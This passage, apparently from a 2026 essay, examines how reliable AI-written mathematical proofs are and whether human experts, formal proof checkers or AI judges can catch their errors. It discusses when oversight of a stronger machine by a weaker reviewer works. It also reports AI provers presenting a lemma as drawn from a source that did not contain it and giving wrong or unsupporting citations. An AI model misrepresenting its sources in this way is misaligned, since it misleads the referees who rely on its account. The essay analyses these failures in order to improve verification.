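Other failures fit different categories in the table above. On the third problem, the UCLA system based its proof on a lemma that it presented as following from published work. The lemma wasn't in the cited source, and the referees constructed a counterexample to it. In 12 of the round's 39 solutions, referees flagged citations that were wrong or didn't support the claims made. Abouzaid and colleagues also noticed that the solutions tended to explain routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. This is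 awkward for referees, who might reasonably expect the hardest steps to get the most explanation.

Newer models take on harder questions but still make serious mistakes. In a case Liu reports, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture Kamnitzer posed in 2022. OSVerify found a major error that an AI reviewer had missed, and GPT-6 Pro repaired it. Three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

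A third study from June, *Statistical Proof as a Window into Human-AI Collaboration* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2026), looked at the everyday proofs that statisticians need. It tested GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on eight research problems, in four pairs covering high-dimensional inference, extreme values, transfer learning and differential privacy. By design, each pair contained one problem where AI was useful and one where it was unreliable, so the even split does not imply a 50% success rate.

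In three of the four successful cases, the models still needed a hint about strategy, a reference or a clarification beyond the problem statement. A few sentences were often enough. Without such help, the models often produced plausible but wrong or incomplete derivations. In long arguments, they tended to make convenient assumptions without justifying them, or to prove something slightly different from what the researchers had asked.

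The right and wrong assumptions can be very similar. One of the prompts, for example, included an instruction not to treat certain genetic effects as random. If a measurement is a fixed effect plus noise of variance 1, its variance is 1. If the effect is random, with variance 3 and independent of the noise, the measurement's variance is 4. Either calculation can be correct, and only someone who knows what the study assumed can tell which one applies.

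Sun and colleagues conclude that the models were better at carrying out a strategy than at choosing one. They studied only a few problems, picked to show a contrast, so their work describes how those models failed more than it measures how often. Later systems have made some progress on choosing strategies, at least in pure mathematics. Liu reports that Pharos, a successor to Danus running on GPT-6 Astra, found a new proof of a known theorem in algebraic geometry, Hartshorne's conjecture, in about 20 hours with no human intervention. It explored seven main approaches and combined two of them. GPT-6 Astra Pro had failed on the same problem in the ordinary web interface, even with many rounds of expert guidance. The need for an expert's hint was transitional if a change to the surrounding software can remove it.

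### OpenAI's October release

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October contained far more AI mathematics than any of these studies had examined. They fell into 372 families, roughly one for every eleven problems the model had attempted. The release doesn't show how many of the other attempts ended in a wrong proof and how many in no proof.

Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that about 42% of the results had a complete formalization, and that OpenAI warned in the release notes that the rest might contain errors. Some of the accompanying Lean files also covered only part of a paper.

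OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. The change log in its own repository traces all three to one sign.

1. The first paper used a convention that assigned each of certain operations a sign, +1 or −1.
2. The proof gave one operation the sign +1. Under the paper's own convention, its sign was −1.
3. The argument required a certain count to be zero. With the correct sign, it was not zero.
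4. The argument in that paper therefore failed. Two other papers used a construction that depended on it, so they failed too.

An invented example shows how one sign can do this. Suppose the count has two contributions, −3 and 3, and the operation's sign multiplies the second. The count is −3 + 3 = 0, as the proof needs, if the sign is +1, but −3 − 3 = −6 if it is −1. After a sign error, the rest of the proof may be valid reasoning from a false premise.

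Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) gives the same account of the two dependent papers. One of the three withdrawn manuscripts was about Weil classes on eight-dimensional abelian varieties, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which is another Millennium Prize Problem. None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In a complete formal proof, the sign would have had to match its definition, and Lean would have rejected the false claim about the count.

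The wrong sign looks like a calculation error, but it could also be a pattern-matching error, and the finished text would look the same either way. Mathematicians in different areas use different sign conventions, so the model may have carried over a sign that is correct in another paper's convention.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and an updated reference, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 金融界. So not all 14 had wrong proofs. A company spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians, tried to correct errors promptly and withdrew papers it could not repair, and compared this to how other research manuscripts develop.

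In 金融界's account of the reply, the spokesperson does not say who found the sign error. If an outside specialist spotted it within a day, the case supports relying on expert readers. If another AI system caught it after an earlier machine check had missed it, the case would instead support the view that human checkers will be needed for less time.

### Are the errors becoming rarer?

AI proofs have almost certainly become more reliable on problems of a given difficulty. The public models that got two of ten First Proof problems right in February could not have produced October's results, many of which have formal proofs. But the studies don't show how the error rate has changed, because they counted different things.

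In the Erdős trial, 68.5% of the gradable proofs were fundamentally flawed, while in October OpenAI withdrew 3 of 722 papers, or 0.4%. Adding the 14 revisions brings the October figure to 2.4%. Most of the difference could come from how each set was selected and checked before release. DeepMind reported on nearly everything its checker had let through, and mathematicians graded all of it. OpenAI chose what to publish, and it reviewed that work internally and formalized part of it before release. The October figures also include only faults found within a few days.

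Liu reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of the eleven October preprints it checked, all of which claimed progress on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. It's fair to infer that 17 is too low a count, but not that nearly all the other papers contain mistakes. Eleven prominent papers are not a random sample of 722, and Liu has an interest in showing that the program works.

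How far the count of 17 faulty papers falls short depends on how many of the 722 papers people had actually read. If readers had examined all of them closely, 17 would be close to the full number. If they had examined 100 and those were typical, the same rate would give about 123 across the release. Errors in a paper nobody reads go unrecorded, so withdrawals can fall because proofs have improved or because fewer people are reading them. Klowden and Tao describe minor and major mistakes as common in the literature, with some never formally corrected, so the human error rate that machines have to match is also uncertain.

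The errors that remain may also be harder to find, because once AI reviewers have removed every mistake they can recognize, the ones left look right to an AI reviewer. Liu and two co-authors had recent Claude and GPT models check an early draft of a proof about the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory. The models found no errors in twelve independent rounds. OSVerify, running on an older model, then found an error that affected three places in the draft.

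Measuring the trend would require specialists to read a random sample of the unformalized papers in full, then do the same for later releases. First Proof needed about 30 referees for 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each, so even a modest sample would take a lot of expert time.

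## Geometric intuition and domain expertise as checks

Reading a proof in full can take an expert weeks, but experts can sometimes reject a false claim in seconds using geometric intuition and domain expertise. Geometric intuition is the ability to judge a claim by picturing or mentally deforming the objects it is about. Domain expertise is detailed knowledge of one field's theorems, standard examples, conventions and usual mistakes. Fluent AI prose can hide the signs of a bad proof, but experts can use these abilities to test the claim itself, and if the claim is false, every proof of it contains an error.

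### Rejecting a claim before finding the faulty line

Mathematicians in every field use quick tests like these.

- Try special cases. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, so someone might claim that it always does. But 40² + 40 + 41 = 1681 = 41 × 41.
- Count dimensions. The equation of a conic (an ellipse, parabola or hyperbola) has six coefficients, and multiplying them all by the same number leaves the curve unchanged, so there are five free choices. Each point the curve has to pass through uses up one. A theorem that puts a conic through any six points must be false.
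- Use a symmetry. A triangle's area doesn't depend on which side we call a and which b. If a formula for the area changes when a and b swap places, it is wrong.
- Picture a deformation. A rubber band around the tube of a doughnut can't shrink to a point without leaving the surface, so no proof can show that every loop on every surface shrinks.
- Recall a standard counterexample. The function |x| is continuous but has a corner at 0, where it has no derivative. An argument that differentiates an arbitrary continuous function is therefore in trouble.

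Another warning sign is that later results become "too easy" to obtain. The cognitive scientist Simon DeDeo reports this in *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023), having asked mathematicians how they notice their own mistakes. This makes sense, because anything follows logically from a contradiction.

All these tests can expose a false claim, but a bad proof of a true claim will pass them. Momus's flawed proof about the Möbius band, for example, would have passed.

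### The turning ring

Take the claim that every continuous map of a closed, bounded, connected plane region to itself has a fixed point, meaning a point that the map leaves where it is. Such a region includes its own edge, has finite size and is all in one piece. A proof might consist of one sentence: "Since the region is closed, bounded and connected, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem applies."

Brouwer's theorem holds for a disc. If someone crumples a copy of a round map and drops it on the original so that it stays within the edge, some point of the copy lies directly above the matching point of the original. But the theorem needs more than the three conditions in the claim.

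The ring 1 ≤ |z| ≤ 2, where z is a point of the complex plane and |z| is its distance from 0, is closed, bounded and connected. Multiplying by i rotates the plane a quarter turn about 0, so the map z → iz carries the ring onto itself. A fixed point would need iz = z, or (i − 1)z = 0, which gives z = 0. But 0 is in the hole, so the map has no fixed point on the ring and the claim is false.

A geometer wouldn't need the equation, because anyone who pictures a ring turning about its centre can see that every point of it moves. The picture also suggests what went wrong, since the only point that stays still is the centre, which is not part of the ring.

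Topologists turn this picture into a general test by cutting the region into triangles and calculating corners − edges + faces. A disc can be a single triangle, which gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. A ring can be treated as the space between a large triangle and a small one inside it, and cutting that space into six triangles gives 6 − 12 + 6 = 0. A theorem of Solomon Lefschetz guarantees that a map has a fixed point if this number isn't zero and the map that moves nothing can be gradually deformed into it. Every map of a disc to itself meets both conditions, so it must have a fixed point. The quarter turn of the ring meets the deformation condition, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it a fixed point because the ring's number is zero.

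The obvious repair is to require a region without holes. This works when the region's edge is a single closed curve that doesn't cross itself. The picture that refuted the original claim suggests that the repair also works for more complicated sets without holes, but it doesn't prove this. Mathematicians raised the question in the 1930s, and it went more than 80 years without a proof or counterexample.

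### What experts caught in practice

Homogenization is the branch of mathematics that replaces a material full of tiny repeated inclusions with a uniform one that behaves almost identically. In *AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery* (October 2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues described their work on a homogenization problem involving an elastic solid with small pockets of incompressible fluid. They wanted the equations for the uniform material and a bound on the error. The bound they eventually proved is proportional to √ε, where ε is the spacing of the pockets, so reducing the spacing from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the bound ten times smaller.

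The AIM system ran on two language models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. One agent proposed lemmas and proofs, several others checked them, and the system rejected a proof if any checker objected. On its own, AIM left a substantial gap. The researchers then split the problem into six parts and did two by hand, one they rated easy and one they rated medium. AIM made real contributions to all three parts they rated hard.

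One of the parts they took over was the cell problem, which describes what happens around a single pocket of fluid. AIM's version correctly required the fluid to keep its volume, but wrongly required the same of the solid around it. If the material stretches by 1% in each of three directions, each cell must grow by about 3%. AIM's equations don't allow either the solid or the fluid to grow, so they have no solution. In the correct equations, the solid takes up all the extra volume.

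Liu and colleagues found that AIM often misread geometric descriptions. It also confused necessary with sufficient conditions and applied theorems that resembled the right one to cases they didn't cover. Liu and colleagues attributed the cell-problem error to poor understanding of geometric structure. That is plausible but not certain, because AIM also made mistakes in the other part the researchers took over, a routine expansion with little geometry. They didn't count the errors, and both models are now well out of date.

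The experts' intuition had mixed success. AIM had relied on a smoothness property without justifying it. An expert correctly judged that the property should hold, but it was much harder to prove than the expert had assumed. The expert then suggested three sets of tools without knowing whether any would work, and AIM found a proof with one of them.

In 2026, Helmut Hofer used newer models in symplectic geometry, a field he has worked in for decades. Researchers in this field often simplify a space by forming a quotient, which means treating points as the same if a symmetry carries one to the other. Hofer caught a model forming the wrong quotient. A circle of rotations acted on two parts of the configuration at once, but the model applied the quotient to only one part and obtained "an attractive familiar space".

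In a small invented version of the mistake, each rotation turns both numbers in a pair of complex numbers (z, w) by the same angle. A quarter turn carries (1, 1) to (i, i), so these must be the same point in the quotient. If we divide out the rotation of z alone, we keep only the size of z and all of w, and the two pairs become (1, 1) and (1, i), which are still different. The correct quotient has the shape of ordinary three-dimensional space, while the wrong one has the shape of half that space, with a flat boundary where z = 0. Counting dimensions would not have caught the mistake, because both quotients have three.

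The model also checked Hofer's work. Before they started on the difficult part of the project, he gave it a finished proof of an easier part and asked it to look for missing hypotheses, sign errors and circular reasoning. The proof passed, and the model shortened several passages without weakening them. Hofer also turned his correction about the quotient into a standing instruction to write down how the symmetry acts on every variable before forming a quotient. This made an expert's insight about one case into a routine check that a machine can carry out. It is still unknown whether the instruction prevents similar mistakes elsewhere, and Hofer wants people to test this. His report covers one mathematician's unfinished project and gives no error counts.

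Sometimes an expert is needed to notice that the model has solved a different problem from the one it was given. Li, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *A Human-AI Collaborative Workflow for Mathematical Discovery*, used GPT-5.1 to study quantum search with several conditions to satisfy at once. Their rules allowed operations that test each condition separately. The model proposed an operation that tests all of them together, which is mathematically natural but assumes what they wanted to construct. They rejected it because they knew the rules of the setting, not because any calculation was wrong. They chose this and three other failures to illustrate different mechanisms, so the four cases don't show how often such failures occur.

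### Euclid's propositions, proved again

Unlike the other cases, the Euclid study includes an error count. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (November 2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. For each proposition, the model could cite only Euclid's definitions, basic assumptions and earlier propositions. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole book three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

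An AI judge then looked for errors. Valid proofs that took a different route from Euclid's also went through a separate AI geometry audit. The audit looked for proofs in which each step seems sound but the steps place the same point in incompatible positions, or split an angle in a way the figure doesn't allow. Two experts, both co-authors of the study, reviewed everything flagged in the Opus runs.

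| Run | Errors flagged by AI | Of these, found by the geometry audit | Errors after expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, run A | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| Opus 4.6, run B | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Opus 4.6, run C | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0 | 0 | No expert review |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 0 | No expert review |

Expert review reduced the count from 29 to 26 errors in 1,395 proofs, or from 2.1% to 1.9%. The three false alarms all concerned two propositions about square numbers. Thomas Heath's English edition, used as the human comparison, also proves the case of cubes, and the judge had marked the AI proofs wrong for leaving it out. The experts noticed that the propositions don't mention cubes.

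AI found all 26 confirmed errors, and the experts cleared three correct proofs that it had wrongly flagged. The confirmed errors included the 11 from the geometry audit, since none of the false alarms was geometric. So AI can do at least some of the checking for which people use a diagram.

The experts read only 47 of the 1,395 proofs, so if their verdicts were right, the true count of faulty proofs is at least 26 and could be higher. Apart from the flagged proofs, they read a random sample of 18 from the 371 that took a different route, and found no errors in it. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 15%, or more than 50 of the 371. The table shows only that the AI judge found no mistakes by the newer models, not that they made none.

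The errors were not tied to particular propositions, since none caused Opus to fail in all three runs. Given a summary of what had gone wrong, Opus repaired all 26 proofs. The errors did tend to occur in the harder parts of the book, where Heath's proofs averaged 755 words, compared with 153 for the propositions where the AI proof cited exactly the same results as his. Euclid's work is also among the most widely reproduced mathematics, and the models have almost certainly trained on it. A research paper in geometry would be a harder test of both the prover and the judge.

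### The argument for permanence

People who think mathematics will always need expert intuition can argue as follows.

1. Intuition judges the mathematical object, not the text of the proof, so persuasive writing can't fool it.
2. Machines lack this intuition.
3. Nothing else supplies the same check.
4. So checking mathematics will always need people who have it.

The first premise describes a real strength. The ring refutes the claim about fixed points regardless of the proof. But experts who picture an object rely on a mental model of it, which may be wrong. DeDeo describes such models as reduced and partial. A mathematician who had only ever pictured regions without holes would think the false claim was obviously true.

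A convincing picture can mislead mathematicians for years, as happened with the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. Its hardest case was a country with five neighbours that already used all four colours. To free a colour, Kempe swapped colours along two chains of countries. Each swap was safe by itself, because another chain formed a barrier that stopped it from spreading. Kempe assumed that he could make both swaps, but the first can break the barrier that the second needs. Mathematicians accepted the proof for 11 years, until Percy Heawood produced a map of 25 countries on which the method fails. Because the theorem is true, searching for a map that needs five colours would never have revealed the error.

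The Italian school of algebraic geometry had a similar problem on a larger scale. From about 1885 to 1935, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques, Francesco Severi and others used a highly developed geometric sense to classify algebraic surfaces, and much of what they found was correct. But they gradually came to rely on arguments that later mathematicians could not accept, and some of their results were false. In 1946 Severi claimed that a surface of degree 6 can have at most 52 nodes (points where the surface pinches like the tip of a double cone). Fifty years later Wolf Barth constructed one with 65.

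This episode matters for oversight because the school's members were experts checking one another. They had learned the same examples and ways of visualizing geometry, so a colleague's second opinion added less than it seemed to. Later geometers had to rebuild the subject on algebraic foundations.

Intuition can still be very good at finding truths when it is poor at certifying them. In 1924 Lefschetz published an incorrect proof of an important theorem, but the proof was, as DeDeo puts it, generative enough to found a field. DeDeo quotes a biographer's remark that "Lefschetz never stated a false theorem nor gave a correct proof". This is an exaggeration, but it describes someone whose judgement of mathematical objects was much better than his arguments about them. Severi's case shows that a community can't always tell in advance whether a geometer's intuition is that reliable.

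### Do machines lack intuition?

The second premise had more support a year ago. The best recent evidence for it is *MathVis* (2026), which tests whether language models can produce mathematical figures in 27 branches of mathematics and finds that they still struggle with spatial and geometric construction. They often fall back on symbols even when the task calls for a picture, and their figures may contain all the right elements without arranging them in a way that aids reasoning. But a model that draws badly may still be a good judge of geometric claims. Many geometers draw badly too, and a model may be able to test a claim by algebra.

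People also still supply some of the key geometric ideas. In 2026 AI-aided searches raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve from 29 to 32. The rank measures how many independent families of fractional solutions the curve's equation has. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that the record curves all came from a method Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, of slicing a particular surface in the right way. The number theorist Andrej Dujella said that "the geometric object that makes these records possible was constructed by a human". But this is evidence about inventing objects, and the premise is about judging claims.

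*MathCoPilot* (2026) reports a small test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each examined polished but deliberately flawed proofs of theorems about partial differential equations. The models rejected all four they saw. But every proof in the test was flawed, so a model that rejected everything would have done as well on that part of the task.

AI's recent results in geometry are harder to reconcile with the premise. The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Erdős thought that no arrangement could do much better than a suitably scaled square grid. OpenAI's model beat the square grid with a more elaborate one built from a higher-dimensional lattice, as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* recounts. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) adds that the method came from a part of number theory that specialists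 in such problems didn't usually use. The familiar picture of a square grid may have held people back.

The six-dimensional sphere is an even clearer case. In 1947 Heinz Hopf asked which spheres have a complex structure. Roughly, this means that one can cover the sphere with patches and label the points in each patch by complex numbers, so that the labels fit together smoothly where patches overlap. By 1951 mathematicians had ruled out every dimension except 2, where the answer is yes, and 6. Over the following decades, some mathematicians announced proofs that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure and some announced proofs that it does not, and others found mistakes in them. An influential 1996 paper asserted that no such structure exists in dimension 6.

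On 23 August 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that Claude had found one. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called the paper "so poorly written that it will take a while to check", and that Alpöge agreed. Experts now think the 1996 paper was wrong, a view they reached without picturing a six-dimensional sphere, which nobody can do. Philip Engel said he did "all the computations necessary" to convince himself and wrote a clearer account of the argument, while Boris Alexeev of OpenAI formally proved a version of the statement.

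Geometers then built on the discovery. *Logarithmic transformations on the six-sphere* (2026) already cites further families of these structures by Jeff Viaclovsky and by Wenfei Liu and Sönke Rollenske. Domain expertise let them understand and extend the result quickly, but it had not led anyone to the first example in almost 80 years of trying.

None of this proves that a model has anything like a mental picture, and it may reason about geometry quite differently. That hardly matters for oversight, because people rely on intuition to judge whether a claim is correct, and a model that judges this correctly by algebra meets the same need.

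### Can anything else do the same job?

The third premise is the weakest, because a formal check catches these errors without a picture. To apply a formal version of Brouwer's theorem for convex regions to the ring, Lean would require a proof that the ring is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. No such proof exists, because 1 and −1 are both in the ring but their midpoint, 0, is not. Similarly, Kempe could not have formalized his argument past the second swap without proving that its barrier was still intact. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005, using a different argument.

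Some of the deepest results in geometry now have formal proofs. The Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–2003, is that any finite three-dimensional space without an edge is topologically a three-dimensional sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Perelman's proof deforms the space by a process called Ricci flow, cutting it whenever it pinches. In *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture*, Zhang, Delaval and colleagues (2026) translated this proof into Lean using publicly available AI models. The main phase took a little over two weeks in September, after months of preparation, and cost about $25,000. The resulting formalization has about 2.8 million lines.

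Mathematicians reviewed about 90 intermediate statements rather than all those lines, and helped when the agents got stuck. During the preparation, for example, an AI system failed to formalize the Hopf–Rinow theorem, a standard result, until a mathematician reorganized its proof. Zhang and colleagues still needed geometers to plan the route and judge what the statements meant, but not to picture the deformation and confirm that each step worked.

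When Lean rejects a proof, the claim could still be true, and someone may spend months trying to repair the argument, whereas a counterexample such as the ring ends the search. But machines find counterexamples too. In July 2026, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, Claude Fable found one to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and above. The conjecture concerns maps given by polynomials in several variables. It says that if a certain determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map undoes it. A counterexample can be checked with algebra, without a picture, by computing the determinant and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place. Liu's references include a formal verification of an explicit counterexample, which Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also published in July 2026.

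Expert intuition is therefore a transitional necessity for checking proofs, not a structural requirement. It still matters wherever a complete formal proof is missing, as it was for more than half of OpenAI's October results. Testing a special case for a few minutes takes far less time than formalizing a long paper, and can reveal that a claim is false before anyone tries to formalize it. Such a test might well have missed the wrong sign behind the three withdrawn papers, though, because spotting that meant checking a convention.

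Intuition also depends on practice. DeDeo argues that mathematicians improve their mental models by using them to make predictions and working out why the wrong ones failed. A proof assistant rejects an unjustified step immediately, which leaves less time to explore a mistaken idea, so he worries that mental models could become "vague and low-resolution." He thinks this is unlikely because curious mathematicians will keep trying to guess what the machine will do. But he was writing in 2023, when people still had to direct most of the work. Someone who gives an entire problem to an AI system and receives a finished proof has made few predictions, and may be less able to notice when the next claim is false.

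## Whether human checking still helps when the machine is more reliable

A reviewer can improve a prover's work even if the reviewer is worse at mathematics. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some effort, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. If a program found the right factors 99% of the time, a schoolchild could still catch the errors in the other 1%. A weaker reviewer can also catch errors in proofs under two conditions.

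- The judge's errors must be partly independent of the prover's. A judge who overlooks exactly the mistakes that the prover makes will approve every one of them.
- Checking must be easier than proving. Otherwise a judge who could not have found the proof can't assess it either.

Multiplication meets both conditions. Long informal proofs meet them only in part.

### Independent errors

People and language models learn mathematics in different ways, so their mistakes should differ somewhat. But the errors that matter are those left after the machine has checked its own work. Suppose that, of 100 wrong proofs, 50 contain an obvious mistake and 50 contain a subtle one. A reviewer who catches all of the first group and 10 of the second catches 60% overall. If the machine removes the obvious mistakes first, the same reviewer catches only 20% of what is left.

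Wrong answers become harder to catch as models improve. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), 15 models judged answers from 15 models and caught fewer of the wrong ones when a stronger model had written them. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones carried an early mistake, such as a missed case, consistently through the rest of the solution. The judges were all AI, but a human reader who looks for inconsistencies would have the same difficulty.

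Reviewers can also lose their independence by seeing the machine's verdict first. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI system suggested the wrong reading of a mammogram. The effect was weaker in experienced radiologists but didn't disappear. A referee who reads a proof after hearing that three AI reviewers found no errors may be similarly influenced. In First Proof's second round, Abouzaid and colleagues told referees to make their own judgements and let them ask each other mathematical questions only for clarification.

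AI reviewers have this problem too. On questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even when the source was hidden. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one. However, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic shared on average only 16% of their errors on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. None of these studies tested research proofs, but they suggest that a reviewer from another company is more useful than a second run of the same model.

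Independent errors matter more as the human and the machine both become more reliable. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) analysed rules that combine two answers according to how confident each party is. In their model, no such rule can beat the better party if the two parties' errors are too closely correlated, and nearly perfect parties need almost independent errors. Their result doesn't cover discussions that produce new answers. Refereeing can be such a discussion, because an objection usually comes with a reason that others can examine.

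### Is checking easier than proving?

Filling in the steps that an informal proof leaves out is itself proving. In *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers, doubts that checking a paper at the research frontier is much easier than writing it. This doubt is part of his larger case against relying on AI papers.

In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) had one copy of GPT-5 write proofs and another check them, and reported settling almost a third of 66 conjectures in number theory. They warned readers not to trust any of the proofs yet, because formalization and human checking were taking much longer than they had expected. Skill at proving also does not guarantee skill at checking. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* that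 Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but was only 50% accurate at grading olympiad proofs.

One method makes checking easier by having a model rewrite the proof as short modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and then check them one at a time. In one olympiad solution, a lemma showed that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero members of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} is a counterexample, since it contains no such pair but has members of both signs. The mistake is much easier to see when the two statements are side by side than when they are pages apart.

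Judging a specific objection is also easier than finding one. OSVerify, the program that found mistakes in eleven of OpenAI's preprints, uses this fact. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave it weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the checker to solve. One of these models scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions to First Proof problems and 0.90 when judging specific proposed errors, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

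So a weaker judge can improve a stronger prover's work, but the judge need not be human. OSVerify found an error that human reviewers had missed in the proof about the Manin constant.

### What an objection is worth

Suppose 10 of 1,000 AI proofs are wrong, and a human reviewer catches 60% of the wrong proofs and wrongly objects to 5% of the right ones. The reviewer makes 6 justified objections and about 50 unjustified ones, so only about 11% of the objections are justified. Most are unjustified, even though the reviewer objects to few of the right proofs, because right proofs outnumber wrong ones 99 to 1.

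| | 10 wrong in 1,000 | 1 wrong in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Justified objections | 6 | 0.6 |
| Unjustified objections | 49.5 | 49.95 |
| Chance that an objection is right | 11% | 1% |
| Right proofs rejected per wrong proof stopped, if objections overrule the machine | 8 | 83 |

If every objection overrules the machine, the reviewer rejects 6 wrong proofs and about 50 right ones. Including the 4 wrong proofs the reviewer misses, that makes about 54 mistaken verdicts, compared with 10 if every proof were accepted. This policy makes sense only if accepting a false theorem does more than eight times as much harm as rejecting a true one. If only 1 proof in 1,000 were wrong, it would have to do more than 83 times as much harm.

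More generally, let w be the share of proofs that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer catches, and f the share of right proofs that the reviewer objects to. Overruling reduces the number of mistaken verdicts only if

w × c > (1 − w) × f

If c = 60%, f has to be below about 0.6% when w = 1% and below about 0.06% when w = 0.1%. As the machine becomes more reliable, a reviewer who was once good enough to overrule it can therefore stop being good enough, even if the reviewer's own accuracy hasn't changed.

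If an objection only starts a second look, and that look always reaches the right answer, checking removes the same 6 wrong proofs and loses no right ones. This takes about 56 second looks, or nine for each error found, which is little work compared with reading all 1,000 proofs. If only 1 proof in 1,000 is wrong, finding each error takes about 84 second looks. The original reading also yields little for the effort, because the reviewer has to read about 1,700 proofs for each error caught.

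Even a fallible second review helps. Suppose another reviewer with the same error rates reads the 56 proofs, makes independent errors, and people reject a proof only when both reviewers object. On average, they then reject 3.6 wrong proofs and 2.5 correct ones, so 59% of rejections are justified, up from 11%. If the second reviewer defers to the first, the figure stays at 11%.

Experts may be most useful in taking a second look at proofs that an AI checker rejects. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested AI checkers on 21 proofs, 10 of them wrong. An ordinary AI judge missed two of the wrong proofs, both of which presented false mathematics in a rigorous-looking format. A stricter checker, which had to justify every step, rejected all 10 but also failed to verify three of the 11 correct proofs. It rejected a step in one of those three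 because the proof didn't state that a certain group was linear (roughly, that matrices can represent it), which specialists in the area take for granted. An expert could settle such an objection quickly, and so could a later model that applied the convention.

### Chess and other human–computer teams

Chess is the usual example of people improving the play of a machine that is already better than they are. From 2005 to 2008, eight "freestyle" tournaments let players consult any computer programs. People could rule out unpromising moves to save the computer time, and compare programs that disagreed. According to Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages*, in 2008 a person with a computer was generally better than a computer alone over a 90-minute game, but this became less and less true afterwards.

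The advantage may not have been large even then. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later program, Stockfish 4, to assess the games. Compared with computers playing alone in the same years, the human–computer teams took 85 of the top 100 places for matching Stockfish's moves, but they did slightly worse than the computers on average error size.

People stopped being useful at different times in different kinds of game. In correspondence chess, where players have far longer to think, a 2016 post signed Tim cited evidence that people could still contribute. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reported that engines had for years been too strong for pairing a person with one to make sense. It added that choosing between engines that disagreed had become worthwhile again, but that a program now made the choice.

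Chess thus needed human help only for a time. Mathematics has the advantage that people can leave a proof undecided while they investigate an objection, whereas a chess player has to accept or reject the objection before the clock runs out.

Experiments in other fields also show that adding people to a stronger machine worsened the results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences by Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were stronger (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

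At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and AI was 73% accurate, but together they were 69% accurate, less than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people were 81% accurate and AI was again 73% accurate, and together they were 90% accurate, more than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

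These results come from older technology, and even then the pattern was not uniform. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect among the studies from 2022–23. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 measurements allowed the second comparison.

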